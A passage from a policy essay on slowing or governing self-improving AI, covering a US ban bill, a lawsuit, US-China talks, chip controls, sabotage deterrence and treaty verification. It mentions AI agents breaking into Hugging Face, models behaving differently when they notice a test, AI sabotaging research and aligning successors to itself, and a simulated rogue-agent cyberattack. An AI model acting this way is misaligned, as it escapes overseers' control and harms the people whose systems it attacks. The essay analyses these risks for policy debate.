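Individuals who violated the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business.

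Dissolution alone might not deter Miller's investors. In the earlier example, the reckless plan paid $400 on average and an ordinary fund paid $110. If the government dissolved any firm it caught, making the shares worthless, the reckless plan would still pay more on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 72.5 percent. Prison adds a further deterrent because executives can't reduce the risk of a sentence the way investors reduce financial risk, by spreading money across many companies.

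### The lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (Musk's renamed AI business) in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs were the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Seven weeks earlier, the Alliance had declined to endorse Sanders's ban, and its head, Brendan Steinhauser, had called for "a more measured approach".

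The plaintiffs rely on Section 17200 of California's business code, which forbids unfair and unlawful business practices. They accuse the companies of violating the state's policies on safe AI development, public nuisance and unauthorised access to computers (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). They also cite a California law that stops developers from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

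The plaintiffs want an immediate order that bars each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its current best model. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic told regulators on 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. This helps the plaintiffs because courts are more willing to order someone to stop when money could not repair the harm.

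The requested order has practical problems. A judge would have to decide whether one model was "more capable" than another, even if it was better at coding but worse at biology. Each company would also have its own limit, so a company that was behind when the order was issued could never legally catch up. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult for groups mainly worried about future harm.

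The case had produced no reported ruling by mid-November, and other suits give little guidance so far. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request is pending. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users, and also want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that the models share human values. In an earlier case in Hawaii, OpenAI argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The companies may well make that argument again.

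### Objections and replies

Opponents most often object that China would continue while America stopped. Sanders replies that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and the bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would join. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms, though he has since rejected a pause. Under the bill, however, the American pause would begin before any treaty existed, and Casar acknowledges that people in the industry have objected to this.

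A ban would also delay benefits such as new medicines. Supporters can answer that extinction would eliminate those benefits entirely. Suppose advanced AI would bring equal benefits every year for a century, but has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction at the start. A five-year pause gives up 5 percent of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to below about 5 percent. If the starting risk is 20 percent, the pause has to reduce it to below about 16 percent. Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, puts the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. The calculation leaves out the people who would die of curable diseases during the pause. It also assumes that researchers would use the five years to make AI safer.

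Libertarian critics worry that the new department, which would decide who may build advanced AI, could favour some companies and punish others under a president who rewarded friends. Washington's unexplained order against Fable 5 supports this concern. Sanders replies that a few unelected chief executives hold that power now. The bill also provides for a board of scientific advisers, but they couldn't overrule the department. Companies would be better protected if the department had to publish its reasons and courts reviewed its decisions promptly, as in the FRONTIER Act.

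### Public support and the next Congress

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent wanted superhuman AI never to be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured the existing approach of fast development with little regulation. The 64 percent includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept a safe superintelligence, so the result supports the 2025 statement better than it supports the permanent ban in the bill. Respondents also didn't have to give up any product they already use.

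Some AI industry employees also support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the same report. The day before the bill's introduction, Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

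The bill will lapse in January unless it passes first, and Casar is already planning a smaller one. The day after METR published its study of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He later said that a "skinny bill" on that subject alone might win some Republican votes. The new bill would need to define the term, which Reason found the September bill uses only once and never defines. Banning only full self-improvement would leave the companies' current practices legal, while banning partial self-improvement would stop frontier companies from using AI to write its successors' code.

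## The United States and China

A ban, a waiting period or a pause in one country leaves every other country free to continue. Sanders's bill would therefore direct the US government to seek a worldwide ban, and Amodei's plan ends with agreements between democratic and authoritarian governments. Most of the world's leading AI models come from American or Chinese companies, so these plans depend on whether the two governments could reach and keep an agreement, and so far they have agreed only to talk.

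### Two accounts of one agreement

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, in Woodside, California. The next round, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese government sees any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two sides did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

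President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives China's text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the American text alongside it.

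| | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both sides agreed on "super intelligence" | Beijing "respects the US side's wording" |

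The last row comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, which reports that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim that Xi liked the term. The definition of superintelligence could matter in a later treaty. Sanders's bill defines it as AI that outperforms people in most domains, but the White House uses the word for AI in general. Depending on the definition, a promise to limit "SI" could cover every chatbot or no existing system.

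The two governments also describe the talks differently. China's Commerce Ministry counts a September session, held during trade negotiations, as the first AI dialogue (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Its Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The same report says US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested narrower subjects for future talks, such as how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents and how to keep cyber and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

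Neither text defines an incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. He said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for alerting each other.

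The domestic step comes first because a hotline helps only if the person who answers can find out what happened. July's attack on Hugging Face shows why this matters. If OpenAI's agents had instead broken into a Chinese hospital on 11 July, the Chinese government might have called US officials the next day to ask whether this was an American attack. US officials would have sincerely denied any knowledge of it, because OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July. The Chinese government would then have had to decide whether to believe a denial that came with no explanation.

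### What followed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

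Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply. On military AI, Bessent said both presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major.

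On 24 November, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the formal dialogue as scheduled for that month. It suggests that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

None of this limits what either country may build. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In the meantime, American policy relies mainly on staying ahead of China.

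### Keeping a lead with chip controls

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell chips above certain performance levels to China. The rules also apply to chips made abroad with American technology, so they cover Nvidia's chips even though a Taiwanese company makes them. The United States and some of its allies also restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the most advanced machines.

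On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also tightened its limits on Chinese use of chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, so Beijing could withhold these minerals in return.

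American policy on chip sales to China has moved in both directions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for some advanced chips case by case. The best chip that China may buy with a licence is the H200, which Bessent calls Nvidia's second tier. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, as did Jensen Huang, who resigned as head of Nvidia in November. Bessent is more hawkish. Trump now says he wants China to get only "older chips" and would also accept selling it none, though he adds that China would then make its own.

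The controls seem to hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Having fewer chips slows training. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, as in the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 29 days on 100,000 chips and 145 days on 20,000. A company with fewer chips can still train the model by waiting longer, but it will find it harder to make up the difference in a self-improvement loop, where every experiment and automated researcher also needs chips.

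Some chips get past the controls, as the unapproved Nvidia chips in Chinese data centres showed. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would make the controls less effective. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to build that industry, and he thinks they are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the controls may work for long enough to matter. But foreigners will find it hard to count chips made in China, so the controls may make a later treaty harder to verify.

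The best American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as cited in Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The figure compares the models' ratings on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. A percentage difference in these ratings is hard to interpret, but if the Chinese model's rating was 1,500 (an assumed figure), the American model was about 40 points ahead. Under the usual rating formula, people would then prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

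Amodei estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, which appears to be a much larger lead than Arena shows. If capability doubles every four months, a lead of that length amounts to 2.8 to 8 times the capability. The two figures can both be right, because ordinary users may see little difference between models that differ a lot at long research tasks. Arena also leaves out models that companies do not release.

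A lead in AI of under a year gives the United States some room for caution, but it is also small enough to keep China competing. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief makes an agreement to stay behind unattractive to Beijing.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to restrain a rival without its consent. They expect states to prevent one another from seizing control of the world through AI, because a state that lost such a contest might not survive. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance, the others sabotage its effort. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this situation.

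A state would carry out the threat in steps, starting with spying, then covertly sabotaging a training run, then openly launching cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and finally bombing them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to keep data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM is appealing because it requires neither a treaty nor trust, but it does require a threat that makes a bid for AI dominance a bad gamble. Suppose a state would gain 10 if its bid succeeded and lose 1, the value of a wrecked data centre, if the bid were sabotaged. The bid is then worth making unless sabotage has at least a 91 percent chance of working in time. If the rival's response would instead inflict a loss of 10, a 50 percent chance is enough to deter the bid. So unless sabotage is almost certain to work, deterrence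 depends on a punishment much worse than losing a data centre.

**Detection.** Satellites can spot a huge data centre under construction, but the decisive change could happen inside one that already exists. Even METR, working with Anthropic's internal data, could not measure the company's speedup precisely. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information, though it might have other sources. A White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Spies who can steal a model can probably also report on how well it does research. If American companies protected their secrets better, Beijing would know less about whether it needed to act.

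In the earlier example, the first two design cycles take 12 and 6 months, and all later cycles together take another 6. A rival that recognised the danger after 18 months and needed 6 more to confirm it, decide and strike would be too late. To be safe, it would have to strike earlier, when the evidence looked much like ordinary commercial progress. False alarms would then be likely, and companies in both countries would always be plausible targets.

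**Escalation.** Covert sabotage is less likely than bombing to start a war, but its effects may not last, because a company can restore a model from a copy and its researchers still know how they made it. Bombing a data centre in Texas or Guizhou would have longer-lasting effects but might start a war between nuclear powers. Mistakes are also likely. A Chinese laboratory that found agents in its network could not easily tell whether they were there because of an accident like July's or as the first step of an American campaign. The best use for the incident channel is probably to help states recognise accidents, which would make them easier to tolerate.

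MAIM may still make leaders hesitate before openly rushing to build superintelligence. It is much less suited to a gradual speedup, in which there is no obvious time to attack.

### What a treaty would limit

MIRI's researchers have written a treaty that would stop the dash altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits concern the computing power used for training:

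- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need a declaration and monitoring.
- Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s have to be in registered facilities, where monitors can check their use.
- Research that would bring superintelligence closer, or make the agreement harder to verify, becomes illegal.

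The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI that is safe. They think it would have been technically sufficient when they wrote it, but accept that the political will did not exist and that better methods of building AI could undermine it.

The fourth rule, the ban on research, is the most intrusive and the hardest to drop. If efficiency triples each year, which is Genewein's low estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Without the ban, the coalition would have to keep lowering its cap until the cap covered ordinary university work.

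*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in the summer of 2026, proposes an international effort to control the pace of frontier AI development, as part of a wider package of policies. In that plan, countries coordinate before any of them seriously regulates its own companies. Lifland and colleagues have since suggested that it may be better to start with domestic measures and move to an international arrangement as early as possible. They think their domestic options could also work between countries, with some changes.

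Unlike MIRI's cap, pacing would let development continue, but AI research could use only models at least nine months old, which people would have had longer to study. Lifland and colleagues add that this delays when AI systems could sabotage the research and align the next model to themselves. The disadvantage is that inspectors have to know which model did which job, while a cap on training requires them to know only how much computing took place.

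The two approaches would suit different beliefs about the danger. MIRI's halt makes more sense if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, because slow progress then only postpones the disaster. But if researchers learn mostly by working with better models, a halt would keep them from getting the models they need to study.

### Checking that the other side complies

A promise to limit training would not be enough, because in the race model a team can gain by secretly breaking it. Verifying the limit would involve several kinds of checks, each of which catches something the others miss.

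Inspectors would first count the chips, starting at the factories, since few companies can make advanced chips or the special memory they need. They would give every chip a number, record where it went and visit data centres to confirm that it was there. Even a small error could leave a lot of computing power unaccounted for. If there were 10 million AI chips (an invented figure), a 1 percent error would miss 100,000, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Chips sold or smuggled before the count began would be the hardest to trace.

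A second method is to watch the data centres. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts. Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal a site of that size. A site with 1,000 chips would draw only 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a large office complex, and it could exceed MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations within a month. Observers also can't tell from power use what the chips are doing.

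**3. Inspect the computing.** Inside a registered site, inspectors could read the logs and repeat the calculations from a few randomly chosen hours on a computer that both sides trust. A mismatch would mean somebody had falsified the logs. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips, because large training runs have to move data among thousands of them. This approach was more promising when training looked different from use. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, just as it does for customers. Companies and governments would also resist letting a rival's inspectors near their model weights.

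**4. Whistleblowers.** A secret training run needs engineers, and one of them may report it. Whistleblowers are the best hope of detecting banned research, because monitoring electricity use can't reveal an idea for a better algorithm until somebody tests it. But they would have much less protection in China than in the United States. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies openly signed July's statement on pacing, while a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners could expect a long prison sentence. Offering asylum to informants and their families would help a little. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report violations.

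Better algorithms weaken all four checks because inspectors then have to find smaller sites. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the secret site with 1,000 chips could in about four years train a model that takes 100,000 chips today. A research ban would slow this down, but the two checks that count hardware can't enforce it.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Supporters of a treaty often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency compares a plant's records with its own measurements, uses seals and cameras between visits, and swabs surfaces for traces of undeclared work. Each method has some equivalent in AI. Advanced chips are also like enriched uranium: physical, expensive and hard to make.

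But the amount of uranium a bomb needs doesn't fall by two-thirds every year. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon, and it can plan inspections around that figure for decades. Enriching uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can find, while a finished calculation may leave only a file that fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency later gained broader access in countries that agreed to it, and an AI treaty would need to provide similar access from the start.

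The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, so the treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for a deal between two leading AI powers. Sanders likes to cite the treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, under which each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The inspectors could check what left the plant without learning everything that happened inside. Inspectors could monitor chip factories in much the same way.

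Those treaties could also work despite minor cheating. A country with thousands of warheads gains almost nothing by hiding one more, so inspectors needed to catch only large violations. If the first self-improving AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a single hidden project could make an AI agreement worthless. This is the greatest weakness of the comparison, but it is less serious if capability grows so slowly that a hidden project would need years to gain that advantage, since inspectors would then have many chances to find it.

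### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

The usual objection to any American limit on AI is that China would take the lead. Bessent makes a version of this objection when he argues that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to stay ahead.

Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down too, because its companies would have less to copy. The table gives a rough test of this reply. It assumes that China starts nine months behind America and would normally progress at the same speed. America then slows to half speed, and the copied part of China's progress slows with it.

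| Share of China's progress that comes from copying | China's speed | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 18 months |
| Half | 75 percent | 3 years |
| Four-fifths | 60 percent | 7½ years |

Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows which row is closest to the truth. The White House memo suggests that copying matters, but the accusation also suits an administration that wants tighter controls. The table may make the reply look stronger than it is, because Chinese companies could still catch up faster by learning from nine months' worth of existing American models. Copying would be much less useful for taking the lead, because once the Chinese companies caught up, they would have to advance through their own research, on worse chips if the export controls held.

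Better security would therefore make an American slowdown easier to sustain. If half of China's progress came from copying, and American companies slowed to half speed but stopped all of the copying, China would also slow to half speed and the gap would not close. Anthropic says it is using its six-week delay partly to improve security.

The objection also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it. If that is right, a lead of a few months could decide who runs the world, and holding back alone looks reckless. If nobody can control it yet, a Chinese superintelligence and an American one would be about equally bad for both countries, and each government would have a selfish reason to stop building it. Xi and Trump both now say people should stay in control, but neither has said he would give up a lead to ensure that.

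The United States could slow down briefly without settling that question. With a lead of 6 to 12 months, it could give up a few months while proposing that China accept a matching limit, and speed up again if China refused. It would need a way to tell whether Chinese companies were really slowing down, and it currently cannot count their chips.

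## Arguments that no response would be adequate

Some writers think no treaty, law or company policy could be adequate, even though money and inspectors might solve the problem of counting chips. They argue that competition will undermine any limit, or that institutions react too late and too slowly. Others would leave the hardest decisions to future AI, which creates other problems.

### Does competition make it inevitable?

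Vinge acknowledged in 1993 that a singularity might be impossible. If it is possible, he thought, progress towards it would continue even if every government were in "deadly fear" of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also expected safety rules built into a machine to fail, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able, and people in competition would choose the more dangerous version.

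The claim about bans is hard to refute because it sets no time limit. A ban that held for fifty years and then collapsed would be consistent with it, though the delay would matter a great deal to people living at the time. The claim is easier to test if it means that competition makes bans fail quickly. A case in which rivals gave up a real advantage for decades would then be evidence against it.

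In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles, although a country with the only working defence would have gained enormous power over the other. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew. The Biological Weapons Convention of the same year supports Vinge's argument that competition undermines such limits, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Satellites could spot a missile defence site but not what scientists were growing in a laboratory. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that competition is most likely to undermine limits that rivals can't check. Limits on AI could be partly checked, since satellites can detect large data centres but not better algorithms.

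Vinge also assumed that whoever gets ahead will benefit. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, models the race as a series of games. It finds that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to the games could create conditions for cooperation.

An invented game shows how this might work. Two countries can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 1. If only one races, it gains 4 and the other loses 4. If both race, neither gains anything. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose each country that races also creates a risk of catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by r.

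| Size of r | Best choice for each country |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | Race, whatever the other does |
| Between 3 and 4 | Hold back if the other will; otherwise race |
| Above 4 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

Vinge's prediction is right in the first row and wrong in the third. In the middle row, the outcome depends on whether each country can trust or check the other. Each government acts on how large it believes r to be, so one that thinks r is small will race even if it is mistaken. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet behaved as if r were above 4.

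The economist Noah Smith revived Vinge's argument in November 2026 on his blog, Noahpinion. He is slightly more optimistic than Vinge because he thinks people could slow AI down if they were frightened enough, but he doesn't believe they could stop it completely. If an intelligence explosion begins once AI reaches some level of ability, slowing AI down would only delay it. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Smith argues that once the explosion began, alignment research would immediately fall behind, and a superintelligent AI would choose its own values.

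His dates assume a fairly mild slowdown. Two years' worth of progress takes four years at half speed but twenty at a tenth of the speed. Even if a complete halt is impossible, anyone who thinks progress can be slowed to half speed needs a reason to rule out slowing it to a tenth.

Smith's argument is also stronger against a general slowdown than against rules that act on the self-improvement loop. Under Amodei's proposed 90-day wait, an explosion might take years instead of weeks. The wait would fail if companies cheated or if a single generation brought a big enough leap, but neither is inevitable.

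A delay that let researchers permanently fix a serious fault would be evidence against Smith's argument. OpenAI's record so far is discouraging, because GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour did not carry over to GPT-6.1 Astra.

Even if Smith is right about an intelligence explosion, his argument doesn't justify doing nothing. He doesn't claim to know that one is possible, and he accepts that a slower pace might let alignment research keep up if progress stays steady. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of an explosion that nobody can influence. No policy makes any difference in that case, so governments should choose the policy that works best in the other 60 percent.

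### Cascio, Wang and the year 2000

In *Singularity Scenarios* (2009), the futurist Jamais Cascio thought the traditional singularity "pretty likely" if competing projects rushed to be first with little thought for what might happen next. But he did not consider this the only possible future, and he wanted political answers. In a later interview, summarised in Singularity Weblog's *Jamais Cascio on Singularity 1 on 1*, he criticised inventors for rarely considering the ethical and political implications of their work.

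Brian Wang, who writes the technology blog Next Big Future, replied to Cascio in 2009 that effective reactive efforts are rare, with the repair of the "Y2K" bug as an exception. Many older programs stored years as two digits to save memory, so they might have read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculated pensions, interest or delivery dates. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed.

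Y2K was an unusually easy problem to organise a response to. Everybody knew the deadline, so nobody could argue that there would be time later. Engineers knew what the fault was and could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. A bank that repaired its systems had no reason to fear losing out to one that didn't, because the bank with unrepaired systems would suffer first. Even so, it is hard to say how much the repairs achieved, because some countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few failures.

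In 1998, Congress temporarily exempted cooperation on Y2K repairs from antitrust law. This is a limited precedent for AI companies because the exemption did not cover agreements to fix prices or output.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is evidence against Wang's claim. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica, and governments signed the treaty 28 months later. They were reacting to damage that had already begun, but the treaty worked. Countries have almost completely phased out CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

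| | Y2K repair | Montreal Protocol | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 January 2000 | None | Unknown; forecasts differ by more than twenty years |
| Knowledge of the fault | Complete, and easy to test | Good, though proof that CFCs caused the hole came after the signing | Partial; a model may behave differently when it notices a test |
| Who benefits from inaction | Almost nobody | CFC makers, until they had substitutes to sell | Any company or country that continues while others stop |
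| Result of acting late | More breakdowns, then repairs | More damage, then slow recovery | Possibly a permanent loss of control |

The Montreal Protocol shows that people can respond well to a threat without knowing exactly when it will arrive, and that countries' interests don't have to be aligned at the start. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, and rich countries later paid poorer ones to stop using the chemicals. Governments could try similar incentives with AI by giving members of an agreement easier access to advanced chips.

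However, a company that gives up its most capable model has no harmless substitute with the same abilities, whereas a refrigerator works just as well with another coolant. Cheating on CFCs is also easier to detect than a secret training run, which leaves no trace in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Finally, countries signed the treaty 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would double seven times in a period of that length.

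### Slow law and fast technology

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He welcomes governments' first steps but worries that they are at least a year behind the technology.

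Amodei also describes the Collingridge dilemma, which faster legislation would not solve. A technology is easy to change before its effects are clear, but by the time they are, people and businesses depend on it and it is hard to change. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic suspected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or endanger humanity by acting on its own, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real risks.

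Anthropic responded by first supporting transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, so that legislators could use the evidence from them to write stricter rules when the risks became clear. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough, and he called for rules modelled on aircraft regulation.

This sequence works only if the evidence arrives early enough. If clear signs of danger appear 18 months before the danger, and Congress needs 24 months to pass a law and bring it into force, the law takes effect six months too late. Amodei's second step therefore depends on a legislature he complains is slow. Six months after his essay, Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law.

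The comparison with aircraft has a similar weakness. Congress first regulated civil aviation in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, and officials have improved the rules since then largely by investigating crashes. Regulators can learn in the same way from AI accidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, but not from a disaster that leaves nobody in a position to write new rules.

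Legislatures sometimes act quickly. In autumn 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of receiving the Treasury's proposal, and in March 2020 it passed a $2 trillion pandemic relief law two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. In both cases the damage was already visible. This suggests that Congress would legislate quickly after a visible AI disaster, but might not act before one happened.

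MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how speed affects human judgment in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They imagine the scientific and political events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

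Accelerating technological change would be hard to handle because people would not think any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Faster procedures in Congress would help with only part of the problem, because officials would still need time to understand what they were voting on.

### Rehearsing the crisis

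Governments can learn to respond faster by practising. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, and decide what to build and whether to cooperate as AI becomes more powerful. Facilitators who reviewed 43 games played over four years found that AI races made the simulated world less stable, and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements, but these were hard to keep. Thefts of technology and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

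These results fit the race model of Armstrong and colleagues but are weak independent evidence for it. The game's designers decided how powerful AI could become and roughly how it would get there, and the findings come from facilitators' observations, not a controlled experiment.

In RAND's exercises, players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and have two hours to recommend a response to a crisis. Rich Girven of RAND reports that policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders played nine scenarios in 52 sessions within about a year. The sessions took more than 1,400 player hours in total, which works out to about 13 players per session.

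The clearest result in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) came from one of its scenarios, Two Moonshots, in which players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Their estimates depended on how they defined artificial general intelligence. Players who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

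This finding qualifies the complaint that governments are too slow, because officials can act fast if they skip the steps that protect people from bad decisions, as they did with Fable 5. The finding also shows that the vague definitions in the American and Chinese statements could affect how a crisis unfolds, since two advisers who mean different things by the same term may recommend opposite responses.

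Another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, came close to predicting real events. In four runs, a simulated committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The report on it, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), was published in October 2025, less than nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But a committee can meet only after somebody has noticed a crisis, and in July OpenAI's own alarm took eight days to go off.

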